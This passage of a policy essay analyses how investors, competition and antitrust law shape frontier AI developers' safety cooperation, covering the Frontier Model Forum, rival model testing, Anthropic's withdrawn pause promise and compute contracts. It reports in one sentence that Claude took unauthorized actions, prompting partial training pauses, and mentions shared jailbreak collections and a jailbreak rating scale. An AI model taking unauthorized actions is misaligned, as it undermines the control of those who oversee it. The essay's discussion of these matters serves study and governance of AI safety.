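A founder whom other shareholders can't outvote still has reason to care about the share price. But markets don't always push AI companies to go faster. In April 2024, Meta's shares fell about 10% in a day after the company raised its spending plans and Zuckerberg warned that new AI products would take years to make money.

Investors wanted Meta to spend less on chips, which would have slowed its progress, but they weren't asking for more safety research, which also costs money and takes years to pay off. Zuckerberg kept spending, and by 2026 Meta planned to put $145bn into compute, about double its 2025 figure. Forlini cites a Reuters report that Wall Street had become optimistic about the revenue Muse could bring in. Investors seem to object to AI spending until they can see a product that might pay for it, which gives even a founder with secure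 control a reason to release one.

SpaceX's investors accepted a longer wait for profits. The company lost almost $4.3bn in the first three months of 2026. In its draft prospectus, it warned that its spending on AI compute, some of which it rents to Anthropic, would take several years to produce sustained profits by its preferred measure, and that it might favour long-term projects over ones that would pay sooner. The offering would still raise about $75bn at $135 a share. Musk's control may have helped him plan for the long term, but the long-term plan he described to investors was mostly to add computing capacity.

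Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that companies cannot slow down because the capital already committed to AI is a bet on speed. They offer no evidence about these three companies, and the claim looks too strong for Meta, which delayed Muse during a year of record spending. But the spending makes a pause more expensive. If Meta's $145bn of equipment lasted five years, it would cost about $2.4bn a month, whether or not Meta used it.

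Meta could keep using some of that equipment to serve customers during a pause in training. If it uses more than half of its compute for them, as Zuckerberg has promised, the idle part would cost less than $1.2bn a month. Pausing therefore costs a company with plenty of paying customers less than its total spending suggests. The company might also use the spare chips to serve more customers, unless rivals' newer models have already attracted those customers.

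## What rival developers share: the Frontier Model Forum and joint safety tests

Zuckerberg won't slow down together with Meta's rivals, but Meta has agreed to exchange safety information with five of them through the Frontier Model Forum. The nonprofit lets Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI warn each other about attacks on their models and other dangers. These positions are consistent because Meta's shareholders lose almost nothing when it shares a warning about a new attack, but might lose the chance to catch up if it joined a slowdown.

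### When cooperation pays

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three people who worked at OpenAI, gives an early account of why AI developers might cooperate. It describes a race in which companies gain more from coming first than from coming second. If one company cuts its safety testing to move faster, its rivals expect to fall behind, so they cut theirs too. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products. This is a collective action problem, because everyone would be better off if all the companies cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

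The argument depends on the value of being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Drug companies also want to reach the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug very expensive for the company that sells it.

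Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate: they trust one another, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose a lot if nobody does, lose little by cooperating alone, and gain little by cheating while the others cooperate.

The invented developer from the first section shows how demanding these conditions are for a pause. Its owners gain $1bn if the rivals pause too but lose $25bn if the rivals carry on, so they need to be more than 96% sure that the rivals will stop. If good inspection let the company detect cheating early and resume training after losing only $2bn, they would need to be only about 67% sure.

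Even owners who are certain that rivals will stop may want their own company to carry on and take the rivals' customers. If that brought in $10bn, they would gain ten times as much from cheating as from keeping the agreement. Companies that deal with each other for years can punish cheating later, but Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would leave less time to do so.

A warning about a new attack is much easier to share. A company that gives one and gets nothing back has lost very little.

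### What sharing costs shareholders

The table ranks what developers could share, starting with what costs their shareholders least. The order is a judgement, and individual cases will differ.

| What the developer shares | Cost to its shareholders | What they might get in return |
|---|---|---|
| Threat information, such as who is attacking models and how | Some staff time | Warnings that protect their own product |
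| Safety methods | Rivals benefit from research they didn't pay for | Fewer accidents across the industry and a better reputation |
| Test access to its models | A rival may find embarrassing flaws | A second opinion from experts |
| Details of its own accidents | Possible lawsuits, regulation and lost customers | Details of rivals' accidents |
| Compute | Chips that could have served customers or trained a new model | Little, unless the recipient pays |
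| Training data | Part of what makes the product better than others | Little |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | The product itself | Usually nothing |

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run the models cheaply. American developers that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure need customers to pay for access, so publishing weights would cost their investors far more.

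### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. Neither xAI nor SSI is a member. The six-person board has one executive from each member company and no independent directors.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts its operating revenue at $2m in the 2024 financial year and $3m in 2025. At the rate planned for 2026, Meta would spend the larger sum on compute in about 11 minutes. The Forum mostly arranges meetings and writes guidance, so it doesn't need a large budget, and its budget is too small to give investors a reason to object to membership.

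In March 2025 all six companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says experts and lawyers spent the previous year defining what the agreement would cover. Members can tell each other about flaws in models, including "jailbreaks" (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). They can also share information about people trying to break into or manipulate models, and about dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or acting without human control. The agreement doesn't cover lending compute or handing over model weights.

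Frontier Model Forum members may use shared information only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including model testing, incident planning and safety research. This restriction reduces the risk for a company that shares more than it receives, which is one of Askell and colleagues' conditions. But the rule is hard to enforce, because a researcher who learns that a rival's model can do something new can't forget it when planning the next experiment.

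The same document says that companies share less when they fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. It therefore recommends that sharing information with other developers should not trigger a duty to report it to the government. That would probably encourage sharing, but it also suits companies that would rather disclose a near miss to each other than to a regulator.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that by February 2026 members had shared collections of jailbreaks, better safety procedures and information about security flaws. It says this helped members make their models safer, but doesn't say how many warnings they shared or give an example of a specific flaw that a member fixed. It also claims that members have shared every kind of information the agreement covers, but gives no example involving a dangerous new capability. Such a warning would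 be among the most valuable for safety, but members would also have more reason to withhold it than most, because it could show rivals what an unreleased model can do.

Later in 2026 the Forum published a common scale for rating jailbreaks that help hackers. It scores how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easily people can discover and use the technique. Executives from five of the six member companies praised the scale in the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. None of these executives, who work on policy, public affairs or security, mentioned shareholders. The annual report doesn't record any investor asking a company to join the Forum or stay out of it.

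### Testing a rival's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models and published the findings. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that such tests are attractive because a developer's own tests may share its blind spots, and a competitor's may catch what it missed. The two companies also wanted to show that rivals could work together on safety.

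Felstead points out that the companies tested only models they had already released. If a test found a dangerous flaw, customers would already have access to the model. Testing unreleased models could affect the decision to release them, but it would also give a competitor an early look at the product and perhaps its release date.

These tests are still the best counterexample to the idea that developers share only what won't hurt their investors, because each company invited a direct competitor to look for faults in its products and write about them. But outsiders could already study the models, so the tests added little risk, and they let both companies present themselves as careful.

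### Cooperation against copying

Investors have a much stronger reason to support another joint project. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors copying their models. In this method, called distillation, a developer sends many questions to a powerful model and trains a cheaper one on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid competitors from doing it with theirs.

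OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. A longer version of the report in Hindustan Times cites an anonymous source who said US officials believed copying cost American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The developers also worry that a copy might lack the original's safeguards and help someone create a deadly pathogen.

The developers may sincerely hold both concerns. The government is also interested, since OpenAI had complained to a congressional committee about the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But if the estimate of lost profits is roughly right, this cooperation would pay for itself even if copying posed no danger to the public.

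### Money for outside researchers

The Forum's members have also helped pay for research by outsiders. Its four founding companies and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with a combined $12m. The fund awarded $4m to 12 recipients in its first round and just over $5.2m to 11 recipients in November 2025.

One grant helped pay for a test of whether a model can solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. The test has 322 questions, some with photographs or microscope images, and is available to safety teams and academics. The companies need tests like this for their own safety frameworks, so sharing the cost benefits their shareholders as well as the public.

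The Meridian Institute, an independent organization, ran the fund until it announced in 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum then took over. Researchers who want a grant to test the members' models must now apply to an organization that those members govern, which could discourage unwelcome research. Even with a grant, researchers can't test an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access.

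### Other explanations for the pattern

Developers have mostly shared information that costs their investors little or protects their revenue. But they might have made the same choices without investor influence. A founder who wants to beat a rival wouldn't lend it chips even if the founder owned the whole company, and a cautious lawyer would still keep the Forum's agreement narrow because antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors.

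Decisions that a developer can make alone help separate these explanations. OpenAI didn't need a competitor's consent to give its Superalignment team the compute it had promised, but it gave the team much less. SSI could have published a safety method without another company's agreement, but it published no research in its first two years. Antitrust law can't explain either decision. Investor pressure could explain both, but so could a wish to stay ahead of competitors.

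### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. They treat some agreements as illegal "per se", without weighing the benefits. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output.

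Felstead thinks joint testing and sharing accident reports are unlikely to cause serious antitrust trouble, because a court would probably apply the rule of reason. But developers would take a legal risk if they exchanged prices or release dates. They would also be in trouble if they agreed not to sell their safest models below a certain price, even if they spent the extra money on safety research.

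A joint pause is harder to defend under antitrust law than joint testing, because a pause restricts output by delaying new models, while joint testing takes nothing away from customers. A court that applied the per se rule would not consider whether the delayed models were safer.

Felstead works through a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers stop work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange this:

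- If each developer decides independently to pause, there is little risk, because section 1 applies only to agreements.
- If developers sign a contract to pause together, a court could well treat it as illegal per se.
- If each developer separately promises a shared auditor that it will pause when a rival's model fails, the arrangement may still look like a joint restriction. But the auditor's independence would give the developers an argument for the rule of reason.
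- If a law requires the pause, developers that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

Felstead thinks OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it might also count as an illegal agreement once the two companies settled the details.

Losing a case could be expensive because both customers and the government can sue, and a court can award customers three times their losses. If the hypothetical developer's joint pause cost its customers $1bn, losing in court would cost the company $3bn. A one-in-three chance of losing would then cancel the $1bn that its owners expected to gain from the pause.

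There is a good reason for this law. If every developer delayed its next model, each would save a lot of money on training while its customers kept paying for the old one. Investors might welcome that even if the delay did nothing for safety. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem for the companies in it, but it benefits everyone else. A judge would have to decide whether a joint pause protected the public or just the companies' profits.

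### Felstead's proposed remedies

Felstead's most ambitious proposal is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. That law requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss. It already seems to cover much joint testing, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. In the example above, losing the case would then cost the developer $1bn instead of $3bn.

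He also supports an exemption for sharing information about serious AI risks, modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. He recognizes that Congress may not pass either change.

Regulators could act sooner. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and Felstead wants new ones that explicitly protect joint safety research. The old guidelines wouldn't have helped much, because they offered the clearest protection to companies with no more than 20% of a market, or to research projects with at least three independent competitors. New guidelines wouldn't prevent customers from suing, and a later administration could withdraw them.

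Developers can also describe a planned project to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue. Felstead knew of no legal barrier to this in 2025, but developers had not tried it. He suggests they may have feared that the department would decline to answer and leave them more exposed than before.

### Whether antitrust is an excuse

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for the industry to slow down and asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. His request suggests that developers still lacked the legal assurance they wanted, 21 months after regulators withdrew the old guidelines. Yildirim also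 reported that the companies' antitrust worries had made many people suspect ulterior motives.

These suspicions are reasonable for testing and information sharing. The Forum's members signed their agreement three months after regulators withdrew the guidelines, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models later that year, so the lack of guidance didn't stop them. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to cooperate than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests. The policy analyst Dean Ball is more cautious. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), he warns that directly sharing even safety research could break the law, and concludes that developers need an intermediary. The Forum may already meet that need, though Ball had in mind either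 the government or a private body with a role in governance.

Felstead claims that fear of antitrust law is keeping developers from deeper cooperation, but his evidence is mostly the developers' own statements. Anthropic, for example, asked regulators in 2024 to clarify what the law allowed. A company with commercial reasons not to cooperate might make the same request.

A joint slowdown, though, clearly carries legal risk. Within ten days of Amodei's essay, AI users in Florida and California had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google. They claim the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes potential harm to paying subscribers.

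The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement and didn't just express similar opinions. Courts have held that competitors don't break section 1 merely by watching each other and acting alike. An essay by one chief executive and public support from another may not be enough, but the plaintiffs will presumably want to know what the companies discussed during their weeks of private work on safety.

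A developer that sincerely wants a joint pause but fears antitrust law could ask Congress to require one. Pausing would then not violate antitrust law, and the government could punish rivals that cheated. The hypothetical developer's owners should prefer this to a voluntary agreement, because they would no longer have to be 96% sure that their competitors would keep a promise.

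## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, without asking for assurance that competitors would pause too. It withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe. Critics replied that Anthropic had dropped the promise just as keeping it began to look expensive.

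### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

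GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says Anthropic had to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic said it might loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition with a less careful company was not enough to justify this.

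In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which included filters on users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the cost was reasonable, and that it applied safeguards as a precaution when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. So the policy affected what the company did, at least when compliance was affordable.

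Anthropic had also loosened the policy before 2026. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing its latest round three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that theft was a less likely source of that danger. Each change may have been sensible, but Anthropic both wrote the rules and judged whether it had followed them.

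### When Anthropic would delay now

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the more ambitious industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. That term originally meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

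| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own models are at least as safe as theirs |
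| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor with weak safeguards is level or close behind | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three, though it isn't in Anthropic's list. Investors and competitors would put the most pressure on a cautious developer in the situation it describes.

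Suppose Anthropic were nine months ahead of its rivals and needed a year to finish its safeguards. After a six-month pause, its lead would be down to three months. The policy doesn't define a significant lead, and if Anthropic no longer considered its lead significant, it could resume with its safeguards half finished.

This makes the promise much cheaper for shareholders. In the earlier hypothetical, a pause cost $30bn, of which $26bn was business lost to rivals. A developer that can resume before its rivals catch up should lose much less of that business.

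While Anthropic leads its competitors, it must delay a dangerous model only if it has clear evidence that none of them will soon catch up. Without that evidence, it can carry on even if no competitor has released a comparable model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* described a stricter condition, reporting that Anthropic would carry on if a competitor had already released a comparable model.

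Anthropic previously had to add safeguards when it was uncertain, but it can now continue development when it is uncertain about its competitors. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. More joint testing between developers could provide some of that information and so make the promise more demanding.

Anthropic has since narrowed its definition of a highly capable model. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model doesn't count if overall AI progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. For example, if progress would have halved without AI tools but they kept it constant, neither promise to delay would apply. Anthropic says it made the change so that the threshold captures the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

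The July version also says that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the policy doesn't cover. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes partial pauses of this kind later that summer.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A footnote in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy already said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. Its two main rivals published similar clauses the following year. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also had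 to announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework was vaguer. It said that the company's adoption of its own safety measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause required the company to keep its safeguards, with an exception, while Anthropic's version 3.0 requires delay only in particular situations. A company that doesn't know what its rivals are doing would therefore have to keep its safeguards under OpenAI's clause, but would have no duty to delay under Anthropic's.

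Four months after Anthropic's footnote, Google DeepMind added a clause that made its safeguards conditional, even though Alphabet's founders can outvote the company's other shareholders. Competition therefore explains such clauses better than pressure from outside investors does. This is weaker evidence about why Anthropic took the bigger step, a year later, of withdrawing its promise to pause.

### What replaced the promise

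Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out how it aims to improve its safeguards. It calls these aims public goals rather than hard commitments. In February 2026, for instance, it set out to build its own method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding jailbreaks through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal in October, almost three months early.

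That is useful, measurable progress, though Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result. Anthropic would not have had to pause if it had missed the goal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October Roadmap also includes a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

The other new documents are Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Anthropic uses them to assess the danger from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development can continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after that decision.

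The board and the Trust have a stronger role when Anthropic justifies going ahead by pointing to its competitors' behaviour. Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but that its own models add little to the danger from everyone else's. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, both bodies must approve the report. The Trust can therefore block the excuse that a company in a race is most likely to use. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so would presumably decide whether the argument played a major role.

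Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, which can't veto them.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Four explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Documents that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Investors wanted fewer limits on growth | A request or condition in funding talks before Anthropic drafted the change | Funding agreements and investors' letters |
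| Competitors made the promise too costly | Delay rules that depend on rivals, and similar clauses at founder-controlled companies | Board papers on the cost of falling behind |
| The Pentagon demanded concessions | Looser rules on military use, drafted after the dispute began | Dated drafts and letters between Anthropic and the Pentagon |
| The old policy hadn't worked | Internal complaints about unclear thresholds, well before the change | Evaluation reports and early drafts |

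Anthropic raised money in the same month that it withdrew the promise, and investors had good reason to dislike the old policy. Anthropic says some safeguards for its higher safety levels might have been impossible without collective action. It cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". A pause to reach that standard could have lasted indefinitely.

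But there is no public evidence of a funding condition like the one OpenAI accepted in 2024. Managers might have anticipated what investors wanted, in which case there may be no document to find.

Investors' later behaviour is weak evidence against this explanation. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic, by then a listed company, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose about 7%. Investors may have been reacting to rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. A six-week delay is also much easier to accept than a pause with no end date.

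The Pentagon explanation rests mainly on timing. On 24 February, the day Anthropic published version 3.0, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the end of the week to relax the company's usage policies. But that dispute was about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the Responsible Scaling Policy is about catastrophic risks. Anthropic had also set at least one of the new Roadmap's goals by 19 February, five days before the ultimatum. Tension with the Pentagon had been growing before then, so Anthropic may still have wanted to placate the government. However, dropping the promise to pause didn't give Hegseth what he had asked for.

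Anthropic gave competition as a reason for withdrawing the promise. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

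Competition doesn't fully explain the timing, though, because Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023. It also acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, one developer pausing while others carried on without strong safeguards, had not yet happened.

Anthropic says its original theory had partly failed. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Yet a long laboratory trial gave no clear evidence that the risk was high. Governments also moved slowly, and American politics turned towards competitiveness and growth.

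A statement from two weeks earlier supports this account. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. The statement also supports the critics, because it means Anthropic rewrote the policy when its models were close to one of the policy's thresholds.

Competition and the approaching thresholds together best explain the change. Investors probably welcomed it, but there is no public evidence that they asked for it. The board approved version 3.0 unanimously, so the directors chosen by investors did not openly split from the others.

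### Whether the promise was ever binding

A promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, since a company would pause anyway if it cost little. Anthropic kept its promise while the safeguards were affordable and changed it before reaching the levels at which they might have become unaffordable. Critics can therefore argue that the promise never bound the company. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and finds that developers' voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design.

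In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic for announcing the change before breaking the promise in practice. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that withdrawing it makes it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. Anthropic also benefited from its reputation for caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, writes that many recruits joined because of its responsible practices. Some of them may have had the promise to pause in mind.

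The loss of trust could make a joint pause less likely. The owners of the hypothetical developer needed to be more than 96% sure that rivals would stop. A rival that has seen Anthropic withdraw one promise may reasonably be less sure about its next one, even if Anthropic would keep it.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, pushed for the change. According to thezvi, he thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Anthropic says it could have formally kept the promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply. That would have been worse, because outsiders would have kept relying on a promise that no longer required anything.

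### Whether pausing alone reduces the risk

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Fried and Reiter similarly expect companies without mission guardians to rush to take any profitable opportunity that a company with them gives up.

The hypothetical developer's pause would cut the chance of a $20,000bn accident by 0.5 percentage points. Suppose its customers move to a rival, whose faster growth adds 0.2 points to the chance of a similar accident. The total still falls by 0.3 points, which avoids $60bn of expected damage. If the rival's growth adds 0.7 points instead, the pause makes the world more dangerous. So the argument depends on how much risk rivals would add, and Anthropic does not estimate this in the policy. It claims only that a unilateral pause "could"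 leave the world less safe.

A pause may shift only part of the risk to rivals, because they would need time and chips to replace what the paused developer would have built. Amodei also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", which suggests that a pause by the leader would slow the others at least a little. But a company that pauses for long loses the revenue that funds its safety research, and governments may stop listening to it.

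Every developer can also make Anthropic's argument, because each can believe that it is more careful than its competitors. Anthropic would have to match its competitors once all of them had strong safeguards, but it has not promised to delay so that it can have such safeguards first, unless it has a clear lead.

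## Compute contracts and shareholdings between rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. That year it also signed compute commitments (contracts to buy or lease computing capacity in future years) for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips and data-centre capacity. It must pay for much of this capacity even if it stops using it. Several of the sellers own shares in Anthropic, and several offer AI models that compete with Claude.

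### Who owns, supplies and competes with whom

Anthropic published its finances on 26 October 2026, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. It described the large cloud companies there as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). The table gives their stakes after the listing, which Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* took from an amended prospectus. Some of the contract dates come from an earlier confidential draft that Reuters saw, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026).

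| Company | Shares in Anthropic | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | Interest in competing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7%, without votes | At least $110bn, May 2026 to April 2036 | Sells its own models |
| Alphabet (Google) | 13.7%, without votes | At least $114.5bn, April 2026 to July 2033 | Owns Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | A small stake bought alongside the listing | At least $44.9bn | Sells its own models and owns part of OpenAI |
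| Nvidia | $10bn of shares bought alongside the listing | About $86bn to smaller cloud companies that rent out Nvidia's chips | Owns part of SSI |
| SpaceX | None disclosed | Up to $120.5bn, into 2029 | Owns xAI |

Amazon has invested about $18bn in Anthropic and will receive at least six times as much in payments for computing. The cloud companies also sell Claude to their customers for a fee, and these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The New Republic (2026) reports that two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of revenue.

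Less is public about OpenAI's contracts because its shares are not listed. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft kept a stake of about 27%, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250bn of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft therefore owns shares in both developers, sells them computing and competes with them.

### Compute for rivals who pay

In February 2026 Elon Musk accused Claude of hating several groups of people and called this "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). In May Anthropic announced it would rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre Musk's company had built to train its own model, Grok.

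Musk said he didn't need all the capacity. Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) gives a more commercial reason, that Grok had far fewer users than its rivals and couldn't earn enough to support the building programme. Anthropic first agreed to pay $1.25bn a month. After several extensions, it expects to pay about $3.1bn a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, probably in December 2026.

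Rival developers share compute for payment. OpenAI's Superalignment team couldn't get the chips OpenAI had promised it, but Anthropic got Musk's chips by paying for them. These sales let the buyer train and sell more models, and the terms made public cover price, capacity and notice, so the sales aren't safety cooperation.

The $120.5bn is also a maximum. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice once the lock-in periods end in January and March 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Musk, who has publicly supported slower AI development, could therefore take a lot of computing power away from a competitor within months. This would be expensive for him, because one customer, reportedly Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

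Rivalry still limits how much compute developers can buy. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see it as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs. Anthropic has had to turn to other suppliers, which raises its costs.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

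Press reports give very different totals for Anthropic's commitments. Reuters counted at least $518bn over a decade in the September draft, about 80% of which Anthropic couldn't cancel or had to pay regardless of use. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that MarketWatch reached $807bn in October by adding potential spending to firm commitments. Anthropic had left its own total blank at that point.

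It filled in the blank on 2 November. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, a Reuters report, gives a total of $895.4bn, with $69.8bn due in the 12 months after 30 September and about $447.5bn due before the end of 2030. Payments on the rest run to 2045. A week later, Anthropic raised the total to $900.9bn and the first year's share to $70.7bn, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The calculations below use the 2 November figures, which match Anthropic's third-quarter accounts.

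Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $16.96bn. At that pace, it would take in about $67.8bn over the next year, slightly less than the computing bills due in that year alone.

### How commitments make a pause more expensive

Suppose the invented developer from the first section, which would lose $30bn in business by pausing, rents its chips by the month. During the pause it can return chips that would have cost it $20bn, so the pause costs $10bn overall. If it has signed contracts it can't cancel, it loses that saving and the pause costs the full $30bn. The rent doesn't add to this cost, because the developer owes it whether or not it pauses.

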